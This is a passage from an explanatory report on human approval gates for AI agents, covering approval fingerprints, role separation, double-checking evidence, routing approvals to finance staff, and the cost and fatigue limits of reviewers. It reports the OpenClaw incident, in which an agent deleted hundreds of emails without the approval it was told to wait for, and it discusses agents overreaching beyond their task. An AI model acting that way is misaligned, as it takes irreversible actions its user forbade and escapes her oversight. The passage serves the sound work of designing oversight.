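5. **The software records his decision and ties it to those exact parameters.** One way is to compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the tool, the payee or the amount changes. The executor computes it again before paying and stops if the two differ. It also marks the approval as used, so that the planner can't present it a second time. If the call refers to a file, the fingerprint has to cover the file's contents, or else the planner could swap the list of customers after the manager has approved it.

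6. **An unused approval expires.** Suppose the executor breaks down on Monday, just after the manager approves, and recovers on Friday. His team may have repaid another ten customers by then. The approval should have lapsed, so that he has to look again.

7. **Silence means refusal.** Saltzer and Schroeder's name for this is *fail-safe defaults*: the system denies access unless something permits it. Cloudflare's example waits seven days for an answer, then stops with an error and leaves the expense unprocessed. The same principle applies when the gate itself fails. Yan's proxy asks a person if no rule matches, if the labelling model fails or if that model is unsure.

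After approval, the executor should run the stored call rather than let the planner rewrite it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when AI agents ask before acting, illustrates why. Agents asked the user a question, received a yes and then wrote their tool calls. Only 56 of 122 calls matched the intended action under a strict comparison. Yet two reviewers examined 40 of the calls made after approval and judged that all of them carried out the intended action. The strict comparison was mostly rejecting calls because of differences in format. A gate that compared a rewritten call with the approved one letter by letter would hold up many harmless payments, while a more tolerant gate might miss a change that mattered.

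### Telling the model to ask first

It is much easier to add a sentence to the planner's instructions telling it to ask before it pays anyone. Models follow such instructions very well. Pochampally gave models from five families short tasks with a written policy that either allowed an action or required approval for it. In 2 of the 600 trials where the policy required approval, the model acted without it. In another 268 trials, the model asked for approval and the user refused, and the model did not go ahead in any of them.

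Two failures in 600 would still matter to the shop. If its planner had to ask for approval before paying each of the 412 refunds and failed to ask at the same rate, it would pay one or two without approval.

Those trials were also an easy case, because the model had the policy in front of it and the task was short. In another test, Pochampally gave ten models no explicit rules, so they had to work out for themselves when to ask. Every model asked less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging an action it was shown. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but in only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but it is still a good reason not to test a planner by asking it what it would do.

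The best-known case of an instruction failing to restrain an AI agent happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had given an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer and shut down the processes.

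Yue said the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the software condensed the earlier conversation and lost her instruction. This is her own reconstruction and may be incomplete. She had also tried to delete every instruction that told the agent to be proactive, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

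The incident is compatible with Pochampally's results. Models nearly always follow a rule that is in their context, but Yue's instruction was no longer in her agent's context. A gate outside the model would still have held the agent's delete requests until she answered. Afterwards the agent apologised and saved a rule to get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may last longer than a line in a conversation, but it is still only an instruction, and the agent still had the power to delete.

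Instructions are still useful alongside a gate, because a planner that asks about an action missing from the gate's list may prevent a mistake the gate would have let through.

### Approving the work of one's own agent

Yue was both requester and approver, which is normal with a personal assistant. The email was hers, so nobody was better placed to decide what to keep. Assigning these roles is harder in a company.

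A requester's one advantage as an approver is that she knows what she asked for. If the head of support asked for refunds and the planner starts issuing store credit, she will recognise the *overreach* (an action that goes beyond the task) sooner than the finance manager would. But she will have trouble finding a mistake in her own request. If she believes every customer is owed $8 when the correct figure is $5, she will approve the wrong refunds for the same reason she requested them.

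The head of support may also want to approve the refunds. She has a queue of angry customers and gains if the refunds go out today, while any double payments come out of somebody else's budget. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit when its output goes through, because someone who does benefit has an incentive not to intervene. They offer this as a principle of good design and don't test it with an experiment. They also point out that separating the roles keeps working when the approver is tired, because it doesn't depend on her judgement at that moment.

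A requester who approves her own agent's work satisfies role separation only if the agent counts as a party of its own, because then the agent proposed the action and she authorised it. If the agent is her tool, she has both proposed and authorised the action.

GitHub users normally can't approve their own pull requests. If Copilot counted as an independent author, a developer could get around that rule by asking Copilot to write a change and then approving it herself. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* prevents this in projects that require approvals. The user's approval of a Copilot pull request doesn't count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve it. GitHub's wording in May 2026 made clear that this applied to the person who had asked Copilot for the pull request. The rule was stricter in 2025, when the person who had assigned the task to Copilot couldn't approve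 the result at all.

So when GitHub counts approvals, it treats the agent's work as if the requester had written it. That seems right, and it follows the logic of maker and checker. But the rule has no effect on a project that doesn't require approvals, and the second reviewer may be a teammate with the same deadline who benefits from approval as much as the requester does.

Administrators can now let Copilot give approvals that count. GitHub introduced this option in September, off by default (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by Copilot's own agent. Neither announcement makes clear whether Copilot may approve those pull requests. If it may, one company's product could be both planner and approver.

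Developers who build their own gates can easily forget to stop requesters from approving their own requests. Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims has fields for the requester and the approver but never compares them, so an employee could approve her own claim. The version for several approvers stops one person from approving twice but doesn't exclude the requester. These are teaching examples, and a company could add the missing comparison in a line or two of code.

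### When a second check adds anything

Suppose the shop wants two people to approve large batches. Let h1 be the first approver's catch rate and h2 the second's. A wrong proposal gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, this happens with probability (1 − h1)(1 − h2). The pair therefore stops

1 − (1 − h1)(1 − h2)

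of all wrong proposals. If each of them catches 60%, the first misses 40%, the second misses 40% of those, and 16% get through. The joint catch rate is 84%. The second person adds 24 points, and a third with the same catch rate would add about 10 more.

Two approvers' misses are rarely independent, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the wrong proposals are easy to spot and each approver catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 30%. Each approver catches 60% overall, so two would catch 84% if their misses were independent. Instead, they catch 99% of the easy errors and 51% of the hard ones, which averages 75%. The pair catches 9 points less even though neither approver has influenced the other.

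In the extreme case, neither approver can see the error. Only the finance manager's team knew that thirty-one customers already had their money, so two people from the support desk could both read the list carefully and approve every name. A second approver helps most when they know something the first doesn't, which is one reason to look outside the requester's team.

Approvers who know about each other can also lower each other's catch rates. The second may skim a request that a colleague has already approved, while the first may relax because somebody else will look at it. If each person's catch rate falls from 60% to 37% as a result, the pair together catches 60%, which is no better than one careful person.

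Two approvers also refuse more good proposals than one does if either can refuse alone. If each wrongly refuses 5% of good proposals and their errors are independent, together they refuse nearly 10%.

### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have tested the idea for longer than software companies have. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first gives it to a patient. In an *independent* double-check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying, "This is 5 millilitres of paracetamol, isn't it?"

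*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 hospital studies and rated three as good quality. Of those three, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. Only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so most of the studies can't show how much independence matters, which is the most important question for the formula.

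Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) did make the distinction in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and recorded what kind of check took place. A reviewer who didn't know the kind of check then compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors.

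Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses thus followed the policy over nine times in ten, but their two checks were almost never independent. Among these doses, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher). A modest benefit is therefore possible. Since only 36 checks were independent, the study can't show whether independent checks work.

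The second check was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses did one for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the double-checked doses, a statistically significant difference. People may check more carefully when they have a reason to, but Westbrook and colleagues did not assign the checks at random, and nurses who ask for a second opinion may be more careful anyway. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per thousand doses.

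The medical results show how easily an organisation can require two checks and end up with something closer to one. This could happen in the hospital without anyone breaking the rule, because it was enough for the nurses to talk to each other. The results don't give a catch rate for approval gates, since a nurse with a syringe is in a different situation from a manager with a list of refunds.

Software can prevent this more easily than a ward can. The shop's system could send the request to both approvers at once and hide each answer until both have decided. To guard against the planner's influence, Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that the approver record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Common tools tend to show earlier judgments first. On GitHub, reviewers can see who has already approved a pull request, and every Copilot review now opens with an assessment of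 whether the change is ready to approve.

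## Sending approvals to people outside the engineering team

When the first approver lacks relevant knowledge, the person who has it often works in another department. A *routing rule* determines who receives each approval request. Without one, the request usually goes to whoever gave the agent its task.

### Whom to ask

A company can choose who approves a request based on the action's consequences, who is responsible for the money, data or customers the action affects, who knows enough to judge it, or who is free to refuse it.

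Routing by consequence usually means setting a threshold. Suppose the shop sends every refund above $1,000 to the finance manager and lets a support team leader approve the rest. The 412 refunds of $8 total $3,296, but none would reach the finance manager unless the software adds up the payments in a run before applying the threshold. The software also has to account for harm that has no dollar value, such as an email sent to the wrong people.

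Ownership settles who can commit the shop. An engineer may understand a payment perfectly and still have no right to give the money away. One run can also touch several owners. In the refund example the finance manager approved the emails as well as the payments, but the support department looks after the customers, so a support team leader would have been a better choice for the emails. (The head of support wouldn't, because she asked for them.)

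The shop avoided paying thirty-one people twice because the approver knew enough to catch the mistake. An approver also has to be free to refuse, which depends on the consequences they would face for refusing. If the managing director gives the planner a task, hardly any employee can comfortably turn down its requests, so the shop may need its outside accountant to review them.

These tests often pick out different people. Authority and freedom to refuse should probably come first, since advice can't supply either of them. An approver who lacks some of the knowledge can ask a colleague, or the shop can divide the request. (The law sometimes demands both competence and authority, as a later section explains.)

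### Splitting the refund request

Suppose the planner finds the double charges with a forty-line database script. The finance manager can judge the amounts and the refund policy, but he can't read the script. An engineer can read the script, but she doesn't know the policy. If either of them approves the whole request, half of that approval is a guess. The shop can instead ask each of them only what they can answer:

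| Question | Who can answer it | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Does the script only read data, and does it count each charge once? | The engineer | The script and a trial run |
| Does the shop owe these people money, and is $8 right? | The finance manager | The list, the amounts and the policy |
| Has anyone on the list already had the money back? | The finance manager | The list beside his team's own repayments |
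| Does "charged twice" mean the same in the script as in the policy? | Neither of them alone | Sample orders with the script's answers |

The last question is the dangerous one because neither the engineer nor the finance manager checks it. Suppose the policy is to refund anyone who paid for delivery twice on one order, but the script selects anyone who paid for delivery twice on one day. The engineer confirms that the script matches its description, and the finance manager sees the correct amount beside each name, so both approve. A customer who placed two orders on Tuesday then gets an $8 refund that the shop doesn't owe her.

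The finance manager can test the script without reading it. He picks a few orders for which he already knows the right answer, such as an ordinary double charge, two orders on the same day, a cancelled order and an order from a customer his team has already repaid. The engineer runs the script on them. If the customer with two orders turns up in the results, they have found the mismatch. The repaid customer will also turn up if the order database has no record of the finance team's repayment after a telephone call. In that case, the two approvers know that somebody must compare the lists.

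The executor should wait for both approvals. If the engineer corrects the script after the finance manager has approved the list, the manager has to check the list again, because it may have changed.

Splitting a request between two people ensures that somebody competent looks at each part, but it doesn't add a second check. Only the finance manager can recognise a wrong amount, so the other approver doesn't make catching one any more likely. Either person can also hold up the whole run.

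### Why ask an outsider

One reason is independence, because a finance or legal department usually gains less than the requester's team when an action goes through. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a similar divide at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. Nuro's engineers hated answering permission requests from Claude Code, but the company considered it too dangerous, from a security and legal standpoint, to skip the requests altogether. Anthropic published this account to promote its automated reviewer, and it doesn't establish that the cautious side was right. But it does illustrate that people who have to click through the requests and people who worry about the consequences can want different things.

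There is somewhat better evidence that outsiders contribute useful knowledge. For its review *Implementing technology change*, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain, analysed more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019. Firms with fewer incidents from failed changes drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to work out what a change might affect. In workshops, firms also recommended having several technical and business experts review major changes. This evidence consists of a correlation and the firms' opinion, but both favour a mixed group of reviewers over engineers alone.

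Sending an approval outside the team needs less evidence when the reason is authority, because someone has to be entitled to spend the money. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a software research programme at Google Cloud, advises companies to stop sending individual changes to outside boards. But it still leaves the boards with business decisions that need a higher sign-off, such as whether to release sooner at greater risk.

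DORA objects that people far from a change may not understand what it will do, and that asking them takes time. Its evidence is about changes that humans made to software, years before companies had AI agents to supervise.

### What DORA found about approval boards

Many companies have a *change advisory board*, a committee that must approve significant changes before they go live. Others leave the decision to a senior manager. Supporters say outside approval prevents failures. The alternative is peer review, in which another member of the same team reads the change.

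For DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), researchers surveyed almost 1,000 people, most of them engineers or managers. Respondents described how their organisation approved changes and gave four measures for the main application they worked on. The researchers then sorted the answers into four clusters. The best and worst looked like this:

| Measure | Elite performers (20%) | Low performers (12%) |
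|---|---|---|
| How often they release changes | Several times a day | Between once a month and once every six months |
| Time from finished code to live code | Less than a day | One to six months |
| Time to restore service after a failure | Less than an hour | A week to a month |
| Share of changes that degrade service and need a fix | 0–15% | 46–60% |

Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required an outside board or senior manager to approve significant changes. DORA also tested the main argument for such approval, that it lowers the share of changes that fail, and found no evidence for it. (One sentence in the report, taken literally, has earlier research linking heavy approval with *fewer* failures. The next paragraph calls the lack of evidence consistent with that research, so the sentence is probably a slip.)

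The proposed explanation is that approvals slow releases, so teams save up changes and release them in large batches, which do more damage when they fail. DORA says its data also supported this explanation. The FCA similarly found in the financial firms' records that smaller, more frequent releases were associated with fewer and milder incidents.

These findings don't prove that boards cause poor performance. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding heavier approvals. If so, some boards exist because the software was already failing, and the 2.6 partly reflects that. Companies with more than 5,000 employees also did worse, which DORA attributes partly to heavy procedures and partly to systems so entangled that one change disturbs another. Entangled systems could easily lead to both a board and slow releases. The statistical link between approvals and performance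 was also weaker than most others in DORA's model (p < 0.05, compared with p < 0.001 for most).

The sample also leaned towards one side of the argument. DORA recruited through mailing lists, social media and its own and its sponsors' contacts, and asked people to share the survey. It acknowledges that its respondents probably came from organisations familiar with DevOps, a way of working that favours frequent releases. Each person also reported both the approval process and the results, so someone frustrated with an approval board may have answered negatively about everything.

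DORA recommends peer review, but its best-known favourable figure is about having a clear process. Respondents who knew the steps for getting a change approved and expected to get through them in good time were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. A board can also have a clear process, so the shop could keep its finance manager as approver and still gain from telling everyone what he needs to see and when he will answer.

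Two further differences limit what the shop can learn from DORA. DORA counted any approver outside the team as external, so a board made up entirely of engineers from other departments would qualify, and the survey did not compare engineers with non-engineers. It also defined a failed change as one that degraded the service, so a script that ran smoothly but paid thirty-one people twice would count as a success. DORA's results are therefore a good reason not to ask the finance manager about the script, but they provide little evidence about whether he should check the payments.

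### Boards that refuse almost nothing

The FCA's review complements DORA's survey because it used firms' own records of changes and incidents. The boards in its sample approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA questioned how much assurance such boards provide and suggested that many were closer to "flight control", which presumably means preventing changes from conflicting with each other.

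As with the plans in Claude Code, the approval rate alone doesn't show how many errors the boards caught. Firms released nearly 68,000 major changes, which led to about 2,600 incidents. Suppose boards reviewed every major change and refused one in ten, and each incident came from a different change. The boards would then have refused about 7,500 changes in addition to those released. They would have caught about three-quarters of the bad changes if every refused change would have caused an incident, and none if no refused change would have. A board that never refused a change caught none, though the prospect of facing it may have made people more careful.

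Major changes led to incidents 3.8% of the time, against 1.6% for all changes. They generally received more scrutiny, but they are also more complex, so this is weak evidence against scrutiny. Firms rushed some of the usual checks on more than 33,000 emergency changes, yet only 1.5% led to a new incident. The usual checks may add little, but the FCA offers two other explanations. People may take more care in an emergency, or an incident may already have been open and nobody recorded a second one.

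Other surveys suggest that a company should choose which changes it sends to a board. *The New Change Management*, by the analyst firm Forrester, reports that effective change management was associated with much better availability. It found no correlation between sending *every* change to a board and availability, business results or the failure rate. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* links effective change management with automation and less rigid approvals, but both companies sell automation.

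### More code, longer queues

DORA's guidance still relies on the 2019 survey for its advice about boards, while its newer reports deal mainly with AI. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises that year's finding that AI lets teams deliver more, but often with less stability. But a 2026 DORA report on the returns from AI coding tools warns that testing and change approval become bottlenecks once developers produce code much faster, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade press.

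Peer review has the same problem. In the conference talk *AI is an Amplifier*, Harvey (2026) counts code review among the bottlenecks that engineering leaders must move beyond. So peer review, the remedy DORA recommended in 2019, may now need a remedy itself. If the shop moved approvals from the finance manager to a colleague of the requester, the queue would be shorter only until the agents produced enough work to fill the colleague's queue too.

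### Routing in practice

The usual response is to send people fewer requests. ServiceNow, which sells change-management software, gives an example of a rule that lets a low-risk change skip the board if it scores above 850 for its chance of success. A program checks the change against the company's standards, and another developer reviews it.

According to Vorwerck, Kai Zhou, a software engineer at Nuro, built a similar prototype for an AI agent. It sent each action Claude Code proposed to a small AI model. The prototype approved about 90% of actions automatically as routine and sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack, a workplace chat program. Zhou shelved it when Anthropic released its own automated reviewer. The 90% figure indicates how much work the prototype saved, but Vorwerck doesn't report who answered the Slack requests, how long they took or how many they refused, so we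 can't tell how safe it was.

When a model decides which actions to send to a person for approval, the person can stop only the actions they receive. If the model forwards 70% of the wrong actions and the person catches 60% of those, 42% of the wrong actions are caught. A better approver can't catch the 30% that the model doesn't forward. The shop could avoid part of this problem by deciding which actions need approval based on facts that ordinary software can check, such as whether an action moves money.

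Zhou now uses Anthropic's automated reviewer for all his coding, except work that touches other teams. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he checks the review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, made a similar exception for emails and Slack messages, which the automated reviewer may not approve for him. Both men require human approval when an action affects other people, but they give that approval themselves, and the recipient has no say. Garner has given Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, in every department, and connected it to its sales and customer support systems, so the person outside engineering may as easily be the requester as the approver.

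Chat suits approvals because people already read it. But if the shop posts a request in a channel with ten members, each may assume someone else will deal with it. And if the finance manager types "ok" while two requests are open, nobody can be sure which one he means. Each message should go to one named person and have its own approval button, and the gate should check that the person who pressed it is the approver for that request.

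### When the approver is away

Approvers outside the engineering team have other jobs, so requests wait until they next check for them. Suppose requests arrive evenly between nine and five, and the finance manager looks at them at nine and at two. A request that arrives before two waits two and a half hours on average. One that arrives later waits until the next morning, so the average for all requests is about eight hours. If he also looks at five, the average drops to just over two hours, and the shop's customers wait about six hours less without him having to read any faster.

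Splitting a request between two approvers makes absence more of a problem. If the engineer and the finance manager are each away one working day in ten, independently of each other, both are in on only 81% of days. If each has a substitute who is also away one day in ten, the shop can get both answers on 98% of days.

A substitute has to pass the same tests as the original approver. If the head of support covers for the finance manager during his holidays, the software would ask her to approve her own refund requests, so it must check who made each request and skip her if she did. Someone on the finance manager's team would be a better substitute, and may have taken the telephone calls.

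An *escalation chain* sets out who gets the request next if nobody answers. The shop might give the finance manager four hours and his deputy another four, then try the managing director. More senior people have more authority but usually know less about the request. The managing director can spend $3,296, but she has never heard of the thirty-one customers, and she is likely to approve whatever has been holding people up. The chain should therefore try colleagues with the same knowledge before someone more senior. A request should move along the chain only when nobody answers. If a refusal also moved it along, the requester could wait for somebody to say yes.

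An approval request should expire if nobody on the chain answers it. A list of refunds goes out of date within days, so a request to approve one should expire sooner than a request to order office chairs.

If approval takes too long, people look for a way around it. DORA advises companies to make the normal process fast enough for emergencies as well, and to measure how long changes wait for outside approval. In the FCA's sample, emergencies made up 3–5% of all changes, but some firms classified almost 20% of theirs as emergencies. The FCA links heavy use of emergency changes to old technology. A shop whose finance manager takes three days to answer should still expect staff to label many refunds urgent to avoid the wait.

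### Official guidance on who approves

Governments have begun to advise companies on human approval for AI agents. Singapore launched a framework at the World Economic Forum in January (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from its digital ministry, MDDI, 2026). FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* lists four areas of advice, one of which is to make people meaningfully accountable, partly by defining significant checkpoints that require human approval. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* adds that companies should divide responsibility among decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, and carry out regular audits because people tend to trust automated output too readily.

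A company could route approvals according to that division. In the shop, the head of support would be responsible for the task, the engineer for the script and the finance manager for the money. The audits would test whether each of them was really reading the requests. How well such advice works is less certain. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who wrote up an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore, include human oversight among ten principles for managing agents, but note that the evidence for these principles varies considerably.

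Routing an approval is harder when the right approver works for another organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents governed by one organisation from agents that interact across organisations, where no single organisation controls them all. Suppose a courier firm caused the double charges, and the shop's planner negotiates with the courier's agent to recover the $3,296. The shop can require its finance manager to approve any settlement before its own agent accepts, but it can't make anyone at the courier read the terms. Unless the two firms agree beforehand who must approve on each side, the courier may dispute a settlement that its agent has already accepted.

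## How to calculate what a gate is worth

Every approval request takes somebody's time, and every mistaken refusal delays good work. A gate is worth having if the errors it stops would have done more harm than the lost time and delays. The calculation starts from the catch rate (h), the false rejection rate (f) and the share of all proposals that are wrong (p).

### Why the approval rate reveals so little

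The easiest figure to look up is the approval rate, because the software records every yes and no. Wrong proposals make up a share p of the total, and the approver misses 1 − h of them. Good proposals make up the other 1 − p, and the approver accepts 1 − f of those. The approval rate is therefore

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f).

Suppose the shop's planner makes 1,000 proposals and 30 of them are wrong. A perfect approver refuses those 30 and accepts the other 970. An approver who catches no errors accepts all 30 wrong proposals but refuses 30 good ones, and so also accepts 970. Both approve 97% of proposals, the same share of permission requests that Claude Code users accept, according to Anthropic.

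Multiplying out the formula gives 1 − f − p(h − f). When wrong proposals are rare, the last term is close to zero, so the approval rate is roughly 1 − f and mostly measures how often people refuse good proposals. If p is 0.5% and the approver never refuses a good proposal, the approval rate is 100% for someone who catches no wrong proposals and 99.5% for someone who catches them all.

The approval rate limits the catch rate, because an approver can't catch more errors than the number of proposals they refuse. If an approver accepts 97% of proposals and 10% of all proposals are wrong, the catch rate is at most 30%. To calculate this limit, the shop has to know p, the share of proposals that are wrong.

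A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests from AI agents and found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience. They may have been catching fewer errors, rejecting good work less often or receiving better code. The study has some evidence that better code was not the reason. The pull requests stayed about the same size, the rise tracked the reviewers' experience rather than the date, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell. But code can improve without changing in length, and experienced reviewers may have stopped rejecting good work over minor issues, which would lower f without changing h.

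### The value of one review

To put a price on a gate, compare it with letting every proposal run. Let L be the loss that a catch avoids, D the cost of a false rejection and c the cost of a review. A proposal is wrong and caught with probability p·h, which saves L. It is good and refused with probability (1 − p)·f, which costs D. The review costs c either way. The net value per proposal is

p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·D − c.

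Suppose one proposal in 200 is wrong (p = 0.5%), each review costs $1, and the approver never refuses good work (f = 0). Ten thousand reviews then cost $10,000, and 50 of the proposals are wrong. An approver who catches 13.6% of them, the rate in Anthropic's test of paid testers, stops about seven, so the gate saves money only if each catch avoids a loss of more than about $1,470. At the 59.6% catch rate that Yan measured among people who had to approve each action of a simulated assistant, the approver stops about thirty, and the break-even loss falls to about $336.

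False rejections raise these thresholds. Yan's participants let 94.1% of the required actions through, so f was about 5.9%. If each mistaken refusal costs the shop $20 to sort out, the threshold rises from $336 to about $730. In this example, mistaken refusals cost more than reviews because 199 of every 200 proposals are good, and the approver could wrongly refuse any of them.

The review cost is also uncertain. One dollar buys a minute from someone who costs $60 an hour. Yan's participants took 142 seconds to make 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, which costs 13 cents at the same rate. At 13 cents per review, and with no false rejections, the threshold would be only $44. But people who interrupt other work to review lose more than eight seconds, so 13 cents is probably too low for most offices.

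For the shop's refunds, the number of payments in each request matters more than any of this. Thirty-one of the 412 payments were wrong, and each would have cost $8. Reviewing all 412 one at a time, at $1 each, would have cost $412, and even a perfect approver would have saved only $248. Reviewing the whole list as a single request might take ten minutes and cost $10, and would save the same $248 if the finance manager spotted the duplicates.

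The formula can also compare two gates. Hossain and colleagues measured catches, false rejections and time for four approval screens. With the barest screen, people caught 45.0% of unsafe proposals, refused 8.3% of harmless ones and took a median of 16 seconds. With the most elaborate, they caught 75.8%, refused 14.2% and took 33 seconds. If p is 0.5%, a minute of review costs $1 and a false rejection costs $20, the elaborate screen is worth its extra cost only when the average error costs more than about $940.

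Using an average loss can overstate a gate's value when the approver misses the most expensive errors. Suppose nine wrong proposals in ten would cost $100 each and the tenth would cost $10,000, so L averages $1,090. An approver who catches 60% of the cheap errors and none of the expensive ones has a catch rate of 54%. With those averages, the formula gives a saving of $589 per wrong proposal, but the gate saves an average of only $54. Calculating p·h·L separately for each kind of error and adding the results corrects this.

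### When approvers get tired

Workload changes h, which we have so far treated as constant. In Anthropic's test, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. With the $1 review and one wrong proposal in 200, that decline raises the threshold from about $1,180 to $4,000, so a gate that saves money early in a session may lose money later.

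Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this kind of approval fatigue. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews and then gets steadily worse. After l reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, l − C)).

With a capacity C of 25, the reviewer is still 100% reliable at the 25th review. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, reaching 50% at the 50th review and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

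Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying a program. Software gave each action a risk score, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the others ran automatically. Turan then varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the software didn't send them to the reviewer or because the reviewer missed them. With a capacity of 25, the best setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

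In this model, giving a reviewer more requests can stop fewer errors, even though an exhausted reviewer still catches one in five. The extra requests are mostly harmless, and they tire the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. Suppose the shop sends its finance manager 100 requests a day, with the wrong ones spread evenly among them. On Turan's curve, he catches 56% of the errors. If software could remove 50 harmless requests, he would catch 87%. Even if the software mistakenly let about a third of the wrong proposals through without review, the shop would still stop more errors than when he reviewed everything.

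Turan assumed the curve rather than fitting it to data from real people, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. The model also leaves out breaks and assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on. The 125 actions were deliberately hard cases that Turan labelled alone, and two-thirds of them counted as dangerous. The 42% and 57% therefore don't indicate how many errors a real gate lets through. The simulation shows that a company can't assume that more requests mean more safety, and that it needs to find out where its own approvers start to tire.

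Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum review load per person for each level of risk. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The formula can be used to estimate roughly where to set the limit. If p is 0.5%, an error costs $500 and a review costs $1, a review pays for itself as long as the approver catches at least 40% of errors. On Turan's curve, the catch rate stays above that level until the 55th review. The sensible limit would be somewhat lower, since each review also tires the approver for the next one.

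### When errors are rare

When errors are rare, a gate has fewer to catch, and the approver may also miss a larger share of them. Most of the evidence comes from visual search experiments, in which people look for a target such as a letter among other letters or a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first such finding, by Wolfe and colleagues. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%.

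*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes two thresholds that seem to shift when targets are rare. Searchers demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they stop looking sooner. They usually raise fewer false alarms as well, and they don't necessarily see less well. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices.

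If approvers behave like this, rarity lowers both h and f. Signal detection theory offers a way to estimate by how much. It assumes that each proposal looks more or less suspicious and that the approver refuses those above some threshold. The rise in misses from 7% to 30% corresponds to moving the threshold by about 0.95 standard deviations. With the same move, the catch rate of Yan's approvers would fall from 59.6% to about 24%, and their false rejection rate from 5.9% to about 0.6%. If each false rejection costs $20, the gate's break-even point would rise from about $730 to about $940. It would not rise further because the drop in false rejections makes up for much of the drop in catches. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that approving an agent's payments works like searching an X-ray.

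Some leniency is also reasonable. Suppose the finance manager thinks a proposal has a chance q of being wrong. Refusing it saves q·L on average and costs (1 − q)·D. If an error costs $1,000 and a mistaken refusal costs $20, he should refuse whenever q is above about 2%. When errors are rare, fewer proposals exceed that threshold, so he should refuse fewer. But if he refuses only proposals he thinks are *probably* wrong, he is using a threshold of 50%, which would be right only if a mistaken refusal cost as much as an error.

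Rare errors may not always go unnoticed. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and on blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they learned after each answer whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead began to count milder cases as targets. An approver usually gets little feedback, since a wrong payment may not be discovered for weeks, so the effect at a gate could be weaker than in Wolfe's experiment.

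Unsafe proposals were common in the experiments on approvers. Half of the proposals in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's were unsafe in the sense that the user hadn't asked for them. Hossain and colleagues warn that professional reviewers who seldom see a violation may behave differently. A company with one error in 200 proposals therefore shouldn't assume that its approvers will catch as large a share of errors as the participants did.

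### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A company can measure f by having a second person re-examine the refusals. Measuring h is harder, because it requires finding errors that nobody noticed. If one proposal in 200 is wrong, an auditor would have to check 10,000 to find 50 errors, so it takes much less work to plant errors deliberately.

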